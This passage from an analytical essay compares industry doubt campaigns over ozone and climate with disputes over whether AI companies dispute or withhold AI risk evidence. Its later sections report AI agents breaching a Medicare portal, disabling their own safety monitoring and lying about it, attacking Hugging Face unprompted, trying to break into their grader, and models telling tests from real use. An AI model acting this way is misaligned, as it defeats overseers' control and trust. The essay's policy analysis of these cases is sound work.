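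The two lists were compiled differently, however. Petersen and colleagues took their contrarians from a think tank's conference speakers, a contrarian report's lead authors and the people DeSmog had profiled. These included politicians and business people, many of whom seek publicity, while the scientists were listed because other researchers had cited their papers. Articles criticizing a contrarian also add to that person's total.

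When Petersen and colleagues compared only the 224 contrarians who had published research on the subject with the 224 most-cited scientists, the scientists appeared in 38 percent more mainstream articles. But the scientists had published nearly four times as many papers and been cited 7.6 times as often. Contrarians received far more attention than their research record would explain, though less than the 49 percent figure suggests.

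None of these studies measured what readers came to believe. Boykoff and Boykoff thought balanced reporting had skewed public understanding, but they warned against inferring a simple causal link between coverage and inaction.

### Party leaders as the cause

In the 1980s and early 1990s, most Americans had heard little about climate change. By the mid-2000s, Republicans were far more likely than Democrats to reject the scientific consensus. The gap was widest among highly educated people, who tend to know their party's positions best.

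Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, argue that party leaders caused much of this split. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of climate skepticism, by quarter from 2001 to 2014 and by year from 1986, and compared it with the messages in news coverage over the same period, which they measured with software. Messages from party leaders, especially Democrats, tracked changes in skepticism. In their account, Republicans heard prominent Democrats take up the issue and moved the other way. They also ran an experiment with 3,000 Americans to test whether such messages could cause the change.

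The news coverage fits this account. Coverage of climate change rose sharply after Al Gore's 2006 documentary *An Inconvenient Truth*, but contrarians did not feature heavily. Stecuła and colleagues report that the American media mostly carried Democratic messages, which consistently supported the science. Republican messages were fewer and more ambiguous until the Tea Party, a populist movement within the party, emerged in 2009. Stecuła helped to write both the study and the chapter, so the chapter is not independent support. In the chapter, he also accepts that industry campaigns mattered.

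Better support comes from a comparison with evolution, another subject on which many American conservatives reject a scientific consensus. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that following the news was perhaps the strongest predictor of conservatives' doubts about climate change but had no influence on their views of evolution. Conservatives' doubts about evolution apparently do not depend on messages from politicians.

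People also judge policies by who proposes them. In experiments that Stecuła and colleagues summarize, both Democrats and Republicans gave more support to measures such as a carbon tax when they thought their own party had proposed them. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) question the usual assumption that Republicans oppose climate policy because they doubt the science. If they oppose it mainly out of party loyalty, correcting misinformation about the science would change few minds about a bill.

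George Marshall, a writer on climate communication, replied in the Breakthrough Institute's *Learning to Speak Across the Climate Divide* to a popular version of Merkley and Stecula's argument. He thinks attitudes grow out of people's cognitive biases, experiences and worldviews, and that group identity then amplifies them. This qualifies the party explanation but doesn't contradict it, since party leaders could be doing some of the amplifying.

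Timing is a bigger problem for the party explanation. Democrats talk most about climate change when a treaty or a bill is pending, and Brulle found that industry coalitions also grew at those times. If skepticism rises during a fight over legislation, comparing it with news coverage cannot fully separate the effect of Democrats' speeches from the effect of their opponents' campaign.

A campaign can also work through party leaders. A count of contrarians in the news would miss a think tank's briefing for a senator's staff, even if the senator repeated it to millions of voters. Leifeld and Fisher (2025), in *Up and Down With… Polarisation*, distinguish "intrinsic" polarization among American political elites from "instrumental" polarization, which leaders use as a tool in policy debates. A lobby has more opportunity to influence leaders in the second case, because leaders who adopt positions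 for advantage can change them when the advantage changes.

Almost all Democratic political elites today accept that warming is happening and that humans are the main cause. Fewer than half of Republican elites accept the human cause, and nearly a third endorse a climate-related conspiracy theory. Changing position can be politically risky. Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman who had advocated a carbon tax, lost his party's primary in 2010.

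### Lobbying and the 2009 climate bill

The best numerical estimate of industry influence on American climate policy concerns the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have capped emissions and let companies trade permits. The House of Representatives passed it in 2009, but the Senate never voted on it. Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying for or against it, according to *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, published by the University of Chicago's energy policy institute, EPIC.

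The economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode first had to work out which companies stood to lose. They used a prediction market, where people bet on whether the United States would adopt the policy, so the price of a bet indicated the odds. emLab's *Political lobbying and climate policy* explains that they compared these odds with share prices. If a rise of 10 percentage points in the odds makes a coal company's shares fall by 1 percent, investors expect the policy to cost the company about 10 percent of its value.

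Meng and Rode compared these expected gains and losses with the companies' lobbying records. Companies that expected to lose lobbied more effectively than those that expected to gain. Using a game-theoretic model, in which each side chooses its spending in response to the other's, they calculated that lobbying cut the bill's chances by 13 percentage points, from 55 to 42 percent according to Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy*. They put the expected climate damage from that drop at $60 billion, which implies that the bill would have prevented about $460 billion of damage.

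A 13-point drop is large, but the bill might have failed without any lobbying. By these figures, it had a 45 percent chance of failing without lobbying and a 58 percent chance with it. If lobbying only ever hurt the bill's chances, it would have caused about 22 percent of the failures (13 out of 58), and the rest would have happened anyway.

The estimate also covers all lobbying, whatever the lobbyists argued. Some companies asked for free permits, others warned about electricity prices, and some of the biggest spenders, such as General Electric, stood to gain from the bill, as Skeptical Science notes. The estimate is good evidence that industry pressure can change a bill's chances of passing, but it doesn't isolate the effect of doubt about the science.

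The 13-point estimate also can't simply be applied to Kyoto. The Global Climate Coalition's recorded spending over eight years was about 1 percent of what companies spent lobbying on this bill, and no one has produced a comparable estimate for the Senate's position in 1997.

### Did the Global Climate Coalition make the difference?

Brulle concludes that the Global Climate Coalition "played an important role in obstructing climate action," though he acknowledges that other industry coalitions, large corporations and conservative think tanks also influenced policy. His broadest evidence is that the government failed to limit American carbon emissions while the coalition existed. But Congress did not cap emissions in the years after the coalition disbanded either, so the coalition's presence alone cannot explain the failure.

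The coalition's clearest attempt to discredit the science, its attack on Ben Santer, failed to persuade governments, the audience best able to check its claims. They endorsed the IPCC's report at Geneva in July 1996, and the Clinton administration went on to support binding limits. Brulle calls the episode a major setback for the coalition. Newspaper readers and members of Congress may have been easier to convince, but nobody measured their views before and after the attack.

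Brulle's stronger case is the Byrd-Hagel resolution, which he says the coalition's lobbying helped to pass. It passed 95 to 0, with support from senators who favored climate action, such as John Kerry, later the American climate envoy. Approving a treaty takes 67 votes, so 34 senators can block one. Even if the coalition had been responsible for 60 of the 95 votes, the other 35 senators could have blocked Kyoto, assuming they held to the resolution when the treaty came up.

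Party polarization does not explain the vote either. Stecuła and colleagues conclude that the two parties' leaders diverged after Kyoto. In 1997 Democrats and Republicans still agreed that developing countries should not be exempt.

The coalition may still have had some influence that the vote count doesn't show. Its years of arguing that developing countries should be included may have drawn more attention to their exemption, or made senators more willing to object before the treaty existed. The evidence is therefore consistent with the coalition having reinforced a position that most senators would have reached anyway.

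### No country without a campaign

Measuring the total effect of a doubt campaign would require comparing the United States with a similar country that did not have one, but the available countries all differ in other ways. Stecuła and colleagues report that opinion on climate change is politically polarized in countries that depend heavily on fossil fuels, such as the United States, Australia and Brazil, and less so or not at all elsewhere. In Germany, the mainstream parties have accepted the science, although the far-right AfD has recently challenged that consensus.

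We would expect this pattern if fossil fuel companies had caused the polarization, but voters and politicians in a country with many coal miners and oil workers also have their own reasons to resist emission cuts. Dependence on fossil fuels produces both the campaign and an audience that wants to believe it, so we cannot use comparisons between countries to determine how much each contributed.

Campaigns also cross borders. Under President Jair Bolsonaro, Brazil's foreign ministry sent a diplomat to a 2019 conference of climate deniers that the Heartland Institute, an American think tank, organized in Washington. Bolsonaro's government put climate deniers in charge of the ministries responsible for climate policy and withdrew Brazil's offer to host that year's United Nations climate conference. Doubt about the science clearly reached the government, but Bolsonaro's coalition also included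 groups opposed to environmental protection, which had reason to want the same policies even if they accepted the science.

Comparing the United States before and after the campaign doesn't work either. The Global Climate Coalition formed only a year after global warming became a major public issue, so there is almost no earlier period of public debate to use for comparison.

In the ozone dispute, American industry publicly fought the theory that CFCs deplete ozone, yet the United States restricted CFC spray cans in 1978, while European governments that worked closely with their producers waited. A public campaign does not necessarily delay policy more than private access to ministers. But American manufacturers also had cheap substitutes for CFCs in spray cans, so this comparison does not isolate the campaign's effect either.

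A campaign might also change when a government acts without changing what it eventually does. That effect is no easier to isolate, because either lobbying or falling estimates of ozone loss could explain why the United States set no new CFC limits in the early 1980s.

Researchers might learn more by comparing places within one country. If records survive of where the 1997 advertisements against Kyoto ran, they could compare how opinion changed in cities that saw many of the advertisements and cities that saw few. They would have to account for how the advertisers picked cities, because a campaign that concentrates on places where opinion is already shifting will look more effective than it was.

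## Do AI companies dispute or withhold evidence of AI risk?

Scholars agree that companies ran campaigns against the ozone and climate evidence, and argue mainly about what the campaigns achieved. People still disagree about whether a similar campaign exists for AI. Critics accuse AI companies of publicly disputing evidence of danger and of withholding such evidence, and the two accusations need different proof.

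### A warning from 2018

Some people doubt that anyone will build superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans) soon, or that it would be dangerous. In 2018, four years before ChatGPT, there was already concern that companies might promote this skepticism to avoid regulation, as cigarette makers had promoted doubt that smoking causes cancer.

No organized campaign to cast doubt on AI risk existed then. Skeptics bought no advertisements and mostly argued in journals. Of 45 projects trying to build AI with broad, human-like abilities, only two dismissed the risks. But large corporations ran some of these projects, and a company can employ worried scientists while its publicity department spreads doubt, as Exxon did about climate change.

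There were reasons to think that a campaign to cast doubt on AI risk would be unusually effective. The experts best placed to judge the danger were building the technology, so they had a conflict of interest. Many computer scientists were sincerely skeptical because earlier hype about AI had ended in funding cuts, so a campaign would have found unpaid spokesmen. Some AI companies also ran the search engines and social networks where people got their news.

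The 2018 warning also covered the opposite strategy, in which a company voices concern about AI to look responsible and so avoid regulation. If both doubt and concern count as signs of manipulation, nothing a company says could clear it, so a fair test has to be based on what companies know and what they disclose. In 2018 they had little to disclose because the danger was hypothetical, but by 2026 their systems had caused incidents and the companies had records of them.

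### How a demand for evidence can delay it

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill to require developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophic harm. He said the state's approach must be "based on empirical evidence and science." Members of Congress who opposed the bill had made a similar argument. The computer scientists Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) answered in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that too high a standard of evidence can make good evidence harder to get.

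Casper and colleagues argue that the evidence about AI is skewed toward what is easy to measure and what has already happened. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and that record made warnings easier to discount. Companies also choose what to reveal. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a web assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but, according to Casper and colleagues, never published an account of the cause that other developers could have learned from.

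They then print three unlabeled quotations and invite readers to guess which concern AI. One is from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965 and wanted no action without "reasonably positive evidence." Another is from Representative Zoe Lofgren and colleagues, who wrote against SB 1047 in 2024. Lofgren's group allowed that the risks might justify a precaution, but thought "current evidence suggests otherwise." The third is from Fred Singer, who argued against climate action in 1990 and found the science "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time."

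The quotations are hard to tell apart, but the evidence at the time of each was very different. In 1965 the doctor was rejecting a consensus that the Surgeon General had reported the year before. In 1990 Singer was writing five years before the IPCC reported a human influence on the climate. In 2024 experts were deeply divided about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, so Lofgren's group was describing the field more accurately than the doctor had. Someone who is stalling and someone who is right that a rule is premature can use similar wording. The comparison is better evidence that an industry could use this argument than that the AI industry is behind it.

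Casper and colleagues make a stronger point by separating two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, for example by banning a use. Process regulation limits how they do it, for example by requiring them to register large models, assess risks and report incidents. Casper and colleagues argue that weak evidence can be a good reason to delay a ban, but that it is a reason to adopt process rules now, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

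Suppose a ban on some use of AI would cost $10 billion and would prevent $50 billion of harm if the danger is real. Officials see a 15 percent chance that it is, so the ban's expected benefit is $7.5 billion and they decide against it. Now suppose a reporting rule would cost $100 million and have a one-in-ten chance of settling whether the danger is real. If it did, officials would impose the ban only when it was needed, for a net gain of $40 billion. That would happen 15 percent of the time, so a definite answer is worth $6 billion on average, and a one-in-ten chance of getting one is worth $600 million. The reporting rule is therefore worth six times its cost, even though officials think the danger is too unlikely to justify the ban.

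Casper and colleagues list fifteen such rules and compare seven jurisdictions as of February 2025. The European Union had nine in full and five in part. The United States had only one in full, which was a government institute for AI safety. US officials had proposed partial versions of two others but had not put them in place. No jurisdiction let courts compare a developer's safety records with those of its peers.

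Casper and colleagues call the cost of these rules small, and some of it is, since the largest developers had already promised to carry out risk assessments. Companies might reasonably fear that the information will later justify stricter rules or lawsuits. Casper and colleagues reply that if new evidence persuades lawmakers to act, evidence-based policy has worked as intended. A harder problem is that companies would write the reports themselves, so the rules need to let someone outside the company check the reports.

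### The reply from advocates of evidence-based policy

One target of the criticism was a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and sixteen other researchers, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. Casper and colleagues found that five of the seventeen had not disclosed ties to companies that AI rules might affect. The five included a vice president of AI research at Meta and founders of several AI companies. In October 2024 a note about unlisted affiliations appeared on the article, but it did not name any. Some of the five, including Fei-Fei Li, Percy Liang and Ion Stoica, listed their companies when the group made its case again in 2025.

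Readers should have known about those ties, but the article was milder than its critics suggest. Bommasani's group wrote that if lawmakers pursue "highly committal" policy, the risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard." A requirement to report incidents is not highly committal, so the two sides disagreed less than they seemed to.

They moved even closer in 2025. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked Li and two other scholars for advice, and Bommasani became a lead writer of the resulting report. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue that policy need not wait for observed harm. They point out that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do great damage without seeing one explode. They recommend that developers publish more about their safety practices and report harmful incidents, that outsiders test the models, and that the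 law protect whistleblowers. Most of these recommendations are also among the fifteen rules of Casper and colleagues.

Bommasani and colleagues also draw on the history of tobacco and oil, but say they do not assume AI companies have the same motives. They note that many AI companies have called for transparency and published safety plans. However, they call the energy companies' internal evidence on warming conclusive, when Exxon's scientists repeatedly told managers how uncertain their estimates were. People debating AI often repeat a simplified version of the climate story, in which companies had conclusive evidence and hid it.

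The disagreement looks more like ordinary science than the cigarette makers' long campaign did. Casper and colleagues thank Bommasani for discussions of their paper. Bommasani and Casper later joined the writing group for the second international review of AI risks, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). More than 100 experts contributed, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organizations. AI companies such as OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic reviewed drafts, but the independent writers decided the final text.

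Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to interpret. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. CFC regulators faced a similar choice in the 1970s because of a slow process in the atmosphere, whereas AI regulators depend on companies that can speed up or slow down the evidence.

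Testing has also become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed before release. This technical problem would exist even if every company were candid. Unlike the cigarette makers, who used uncertainty to justify doing nothing, some AI companies have treated it as a reason for caution. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

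### Who controls the evidence

Anyone with temperature and carbon dioxide records could study global warming without Exxon's help. Outsiders have a harder time studying AI because a few companies own the most capable models, the computers that run them and the logs of how people use them. Bommasani and colleagues cite an index that scores major developers on how much they disclose. In 2024 the developers averaged 31 percent for information about how they reduce risks and 15 percent for information about their models' effects after release. Low scores can reflect trade secrets or neglect as well as concealment, but whatever the reason, the missing information limits what outsiders can check.

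These companies also fund university research. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025), which argues for the tobacco comparison, cites a 2020 study of a few prestigious universities, which found that 88 percent of AI faculty and 97 percent of ethics faculty had at some point worked for large technology companies or taken their money. The count would include people who left such jobs years ago. The study shows that independent experts are scarce, which makes bias more likely and harder to detect, but it does not measure bias.

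*Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, by Carson Ezell and Benjamin Bucknall, uses the history of the tobacco, drug and chemical industries to identify four kinds of practice through which AI developers could distort the record. The table matches each with an older case and the nearest example from the AI debate.

| Practice | Older case | Nearest AI example |
|---|---|---|
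| Influencing what gets studied, and how | Cigarette makers paid for research on asbestos and cancer | Universities rely on company money and computing power |
| Controlling who sees the results | The Global Climate Coalition cut its expert's verdict on contrarian scientists | Microsoft published no account of why Bing Chat made threats |
| Shaping which evidence people trust | Frederick Seitz accused Ben Santer of corrupting peer review | Researchers calling for more evidence left out their company ties |
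| Avoiding acknowledgment of a risk | Cigarette makers called the cancer link an open question for decades | Lawyers advise companies in general not to put dangers in writing |

The AI examples are all weaker evidence of an organized campaign than the ozone and climate ones. A missing report and an incomplete disclosure could be carelessness, and nobody has shown that a plan like the American Petroleum Institute's from 1998 was behind them.

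An AI company that feared lawsuits might have few incriminating memos, so a lack of them is weaker evidence that it had no plan to spread doubt than it would have been in 1970. Casper and colleagues quote legal guidance warning that an engineer's email about a design flaw may later help a plaintiff, and they cite a 1981 case that Ford lost partly because of its internal communications. The tobacco lawsuits taught companies the same lesson. Requiring documentation would help, because a company could no longer protect itself by writing nothing down.

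Ezell and Bucknall suggest seven types of remedy, including outside risk assessments, limits on confidentiality and protection for people who report risks. They also consider requiring companies to run certain experiments, since a company cannot be made to disclose a study it never ran.

### Corporate influence in 100 news articles

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) tried to count the AI industry's methods of influence in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers rules or regulators toward its own benefit at the public's expense. They used earlier research and press reports to list 27 mechanisms, including lobbying, retaliation against whistleblowers, playing down risks and hiring former officials. They then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles.

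Of the 100 articles, 75 came from Reuters coverage of three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, which included the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act. The other 25 came from a private forum where researchers shared news about AI regulation. Two people read each article separately and labeled the mechanisms they found. They picked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles and had none in common in 35, so they discussed their differences until they agreed or dropped the label.

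The researchers' final count was 249 instances, and only 11 articles had none. That so few had none is unsurprising, because the researchers kept only articles with certain words in the title, including "OpenAI," "Google," "Musk" and "antitrust," which favors stories about companies in conflict with governments. The forum articles averaged 3.2 instances each, compared with 2.3 for Reuters. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the forum articles and 3 percent of the Reuters ones, so its apparent frequency depends heavily on who picked the articles.

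The 3 percent figure also cannot mean that lobbying was rare, since technology laws were among the most heavily lobbied in Europe. Reporters can cover a speech or a court case more easily than a private meeting, so news articles undercount the hidden practices that would matter most to a charge of withholding evidence. The articles also don't show what a company's staff believed. Birhane and colleagues do not claim that the mechanisms changed any law, and their count is not enough to support their call for policymakers to treat capture as an emergency.

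About half the articles in the study contained a justification for light regulation. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 percent of all articles. Complaints about red tape appeared in 15 percent, competitiveness in 12 percent and inconsistent rules in 7 percent. A company can make any of these arguments without disputing that AI is dangerous. In the inequality p × H > C, they are claims that C, the expected cost of acting, is higher. The Global Climate Coalition moved toward this kind of argument in 1995, after years of stressing scientific uncertainty, whereas the AI industry seems to have relied on it from the start.

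Many of the most frequent mechanisms involved companies breaking or stretching laws on competition, privacy, copyright and labor. Those may be serious offenses, but they have little to do with evidence of AI risk, so a count of corporate influence does not show how common doubt campaigns are.

### What OpenAI disclosed, and when

The accusation that AI companies withhold evidence is easier to test on particular incidents. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable."

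A three-month gap is long for a breach of a government health system. If OpenAI's staff knew about the breach in June, they withheld the information from the government with the strongest claim to it. If they discovered it much later, the company had failed to monitor its own agent, which is alarming for a different reason. The two dates alone do not show which of these happened or what the company's motive was.

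Voluntary promises did not clearly cover such a case. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that tracks AI companies, quotes Google's policy as an example in *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). Google would "aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities" if Google itself judged that a model had reached a dangerous level of ability and posed an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety." A breach with minor effects would fall well below that threshold. The Institute also describes an information-sharing agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but that agreement is between companies, so Australia would not necessarily have learned anything through it.

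OpenAI has also published damaging information about itself. By October 16, 2026, it had described 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Four days later it added two recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this might be "benign" persistence at a task but that it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

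OpenAI's disclosure is nearly the opposite of what the cigarette makers did. A company trying to make a risk look doubtful would not normally publish a list of examples or admit that it could not explain one. But OpenAI chose which incidents to list. Outsiders cannot tell how many it left out or how many tasks the agents completed without trouble, so they cannot calculate how often incidents occur. Casper and colleagues warn that voluntary openness can mislead by revealing only what flatters a company. These disclosures were unflattering, but regulators would still need the full log to judge how common such behavior is.

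The best-known dispute over suppressed research began in November 2020, when Google managers told Timnit Gebru, who helped lead the company's AI ethics team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of Google employees from it. Gebru says Google fired her in the dispute that followed, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Google's head of AI said the paper had overlooked relevant research. Emily Bender, Gebru and their coauthors published it in 2021 as *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*.

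Google's objection may have been sincere, but a company that can veto its researchers' papers can also filter what the public learns. Google was stricter in this case than Exxon, whose scientists published their climate findings while its advertisements expressed doubt. Google failed to stop the paper partly because some of the authors worked at a university and the paper drew mostly on published work. A study that needed Google's private data would have been much easier to stop.

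### Spending against AI laws

OpenAI president Greg Brockman, Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI, have backed super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections. Birhane and colleagues estimate the pledges at tens of millions of dollars, intended to promote "industry-friendly policies" and a favorable image of the industry. This is at least comparable to the $13 million that industry groups spent on advertisements against the Kyoto treaty in 1997. Meta also spent millions on a campaign that presented data centers as good for farm towns in Iowa and New Mexico.

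Amazon, Google, Meta and Apple each contributed $1 million to Donald Trump, and Elon Musk gave $250 million to groups supporting Trump before the 2024 election. These donations are limited evidence about AI policy because all of the donors had other business with the government, including antitrust cases and rocket contracts, and Musk has warned about the dangers of AI.

Super PAC funding is more relevant, because the donors want particular AI policies. It has two of the three marks of a doubt campaign, since it is organized and the donors want to prevent or delay rules. Funding alone does not establish the third, which is a conflict between private knowledge and public statements or an effort to hide who is paying. A candidate who opposes AI laws because they might slow growth is arguing about costs, which voters can weigh.

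Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in 2024 that lawmakers should go beyond existing rules only once they understood AI's "marginal risk," the danger it adds to what computers already pose. In a passage quoted by Casper and colleagues, he described the debate about that risk as resting largely on "research questions and hypotheticals." Marginal risk is a sensible measure, since a chatbot that repeats what a search engine would find adds little danger. But requiring lawmakers to understand it before they make any new rule favors delay, because outsiders often need the companies' data to measure it.

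### The president's "hoax" remark

On September 14, 2026, President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax," the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). He had long used the same word for global warming.

Trump's tone soon changed. On October 4 he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force," led by the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails," as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, 2026, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, 2026, *Trump warns against robust regulations*).

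His stated reasons changed more than his position on strict rules. In September he denied the danger, and by November he accepted some danger but objected that regulation would be a disadvantage in competition with China. The EPA similarly dropped its argument that climate science was uncertain but kept the repeal. Opponents of regulation may concede a risk and still oppose rules for other reasons, so a concession does not necessarily make regulation more likely.

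There is no evidence that a company gave Trump the word "hoax." Bush's officials credited the Global Climate Coalition, a standing body that existed to question climate evidence, with influencing his rejection of Kyoto. The AI industry has no known equivalent. Sponsoring one would also be awkward for AI companies because several of their leaders have publicly warned about the technology.

Much of the doubt about AI risk arises without an organized campaign. Many computer scientists are skeptical for their own reasons, and politicians who dislike regulation can quote them. Political spending by investors and executives is the closest thing to an organized effort. Andreessen Horowitz's conduct most resembles the ozone and climate campaigns, because the firm spends money to influence AI laws while one of its partners, Martin Casado, publicly questions the evidence for new ones. But Casado made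 his case under the firm's name, and nothing in it suggests that he privately believed the opposite.

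## Where does the comparison between climate doubt and AI risk disputes break down?

The leading AI companies publicly warn that their own products are dangerous. This is the largest difference from the earlier disputes, in which CFC makers and oil companies asked governments to wait for better evidence. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower progress and government standards.

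### Warnings from the makers

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already warned in a January 2026 essay of the "real danger" that superhuman AI would do civilization-level damage unless people intervened quickly, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wanted governments to act faster and compared political institutions to Treebeard, a tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to greet another tree. In 1995, by contrast, the Global Climate Coalition's planners wanted Americans to believe that waiting carried no penalty.

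Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which asks the industry to slow the growth of its models' capabilities. He argued that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work on their successors. He also cited an attack by a group of OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Nobody had asked the agents to attack it, and they also tried to break into the system that graded their performance. The attack did little damage, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in losses.

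His plan has three steps:

- Every leading developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI advances. Some of this needs government support, because companies cannot easily make such agreements legally.
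- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones and find ways to verify it.

On September 23, Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the UN Security Council for global cooperation on safety standards. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports that they spoke amid warnings that AI systems could soon escape human control. Altman also asked for fast reporting of incidents. Amodei said that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole," then added that Anthropic believed it had the industry's best record of preventing such risks.

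ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that both companies had released new models in the week since they first called for pacing. The releases did not break Amodei's promise, since he wrote that pacing does not mean halting technical progress. But a promise that allows new releases is hard to check. Altman told the council that OpenAI had slowed down in the past, and outsiders cannot easily confirm a delay that a company did not make public.

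Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, called Amodei's remedies "relatively toothless" and saw no real indication that Anthropic was reining in its development. Legum wrote within two weeks of Amodei's essay, too soon to expect much change. By Amodei's own account, however, only the first step binds Anthropic now, and it requires the company to admit inspectors but does not require it to slow down.

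### Marketing, distraction and blame

Some critics think AI companies' warnings about AI serve the companies. In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Newport calls the warnings "doom trolling." He imagines Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames and that it can do nothing about this as long as less cautious carmakers exist. He argues that if a company believes its warnings, it should stop work and try to stop its rivals too, and that otherwise it is frightening millions of people to enrich its shareholders.

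Newport's argument doesn't cover a company that thinks a careful developer makes the whole industry safer. Suppose Anthropic puts the risk of disaster at 10 percent if it quits and 9 percent if it stays and others copy its methods. By that estimate it should stay, but if its presence speeds up the race and the true risk if it stays is 11 percent, it should quit. Outsiders cannot check such an estimate, and the company making it has billions of dollars at stake.

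The claim that companies exaggerate is easier to test. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within 6 months typically took 6 to 18. Most AI experts had expected too little, and so had "superforecasters," the people with the best records of predicting world events. The result favors Todd's 2025 argument that human-level AI by 2030 was a real possibility, but he also scored his own forecasts as too low. His scores cover what AI can do and don't test the warnings of catastrophe.

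Other critics see the warnings as a distraction from present harms. One is Kayser-Bril (2026), who wrote *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* for AlgorithmWatch, a group that follows automated decision-making. Kayser-Bril argues that executives reverse the cigarette makers' method by talking about future threats so that politicians pay less attention to documented ones. In early 2023, European officials negotiating the AI Act were discussing discrimination and deepfakes. That March, Elon Musk and other executives signed an open letter calling for a pause on new language models, but none of them paused. By September, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen was repeating a warning about extinction and praising voluntary rules that American companies had designed. Kayser-Bril adds that she later pushed to weaken the AI Act.

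The order of events fits this theory, but ChatGPT had appeared only a few months before the letter and had given officials their own reason to worry. The Future of Life Institute coordinated the letter (Sinha, 2026, *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*), so it was not purely the executives' project. The European Union also adopted the AI Act. Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives made a secret agreement and thinks it more likely that they noticed the message worked. If so, they were taking advantage of a fear, which falls short of an organized campaign.

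Kayser-Bril also points out that technology companies still use doubt when it suits them. In a 2026 trial over whether Meta and YouTube had designed addictive products, the companies' experts argued that the evidence was too weak to blame them. A company that warns of a distant danger may therefore still dispute a present one.

The computer scientist Talia Ringer (2026) argues in *AI Company Leaders Capitalize on Fear to Lobby for Regulations* that talk of AI choosing to destroy humanity lets companies "launder responsibility" for tools they decided to build. This is a fair objection to saying that the agents carried out the Hugging Face attack by themselves, because people at OpenAI designed the test that the agents escaped. The objection applies less to Amodei's essay, since he told every developer to act as if the incident had been its own and proposed putting inspectors inside the companies.

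### Rules that suit the largest companies

The most common suspicion is that alarm leads to rules that only large companies can afford. If a safety rule cost each developer $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 percent of it on the rule, while a start-up with $50 million would spend 40 percent. The large company could welcome the rule even if it thought the danger was imaginary. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) makes the related argument that fear of superintelligence is making AI less transparent and concentrating it in fewer hands.

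Amodei's plan would affect small companies less than this example suggests, because it applies only to the most advanced developers. But newcomers would still find it harder to join them. His proposal that competitors jointly limit the pace of progress also resembles a cartel, in which rivals agree to hold back output, so it is reasonable that such an agreement would need government permission. Amodei acknowledges that people accuse his company of seeking regulatory capture.

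A company's financial interest in a rule is poor evidence about whether the danger is real. DuPont supported an ozone treaty in 1986 partly because it would bind European competitors and create a market for substitutes, but CFCs were in fact destroying the ozone layer.

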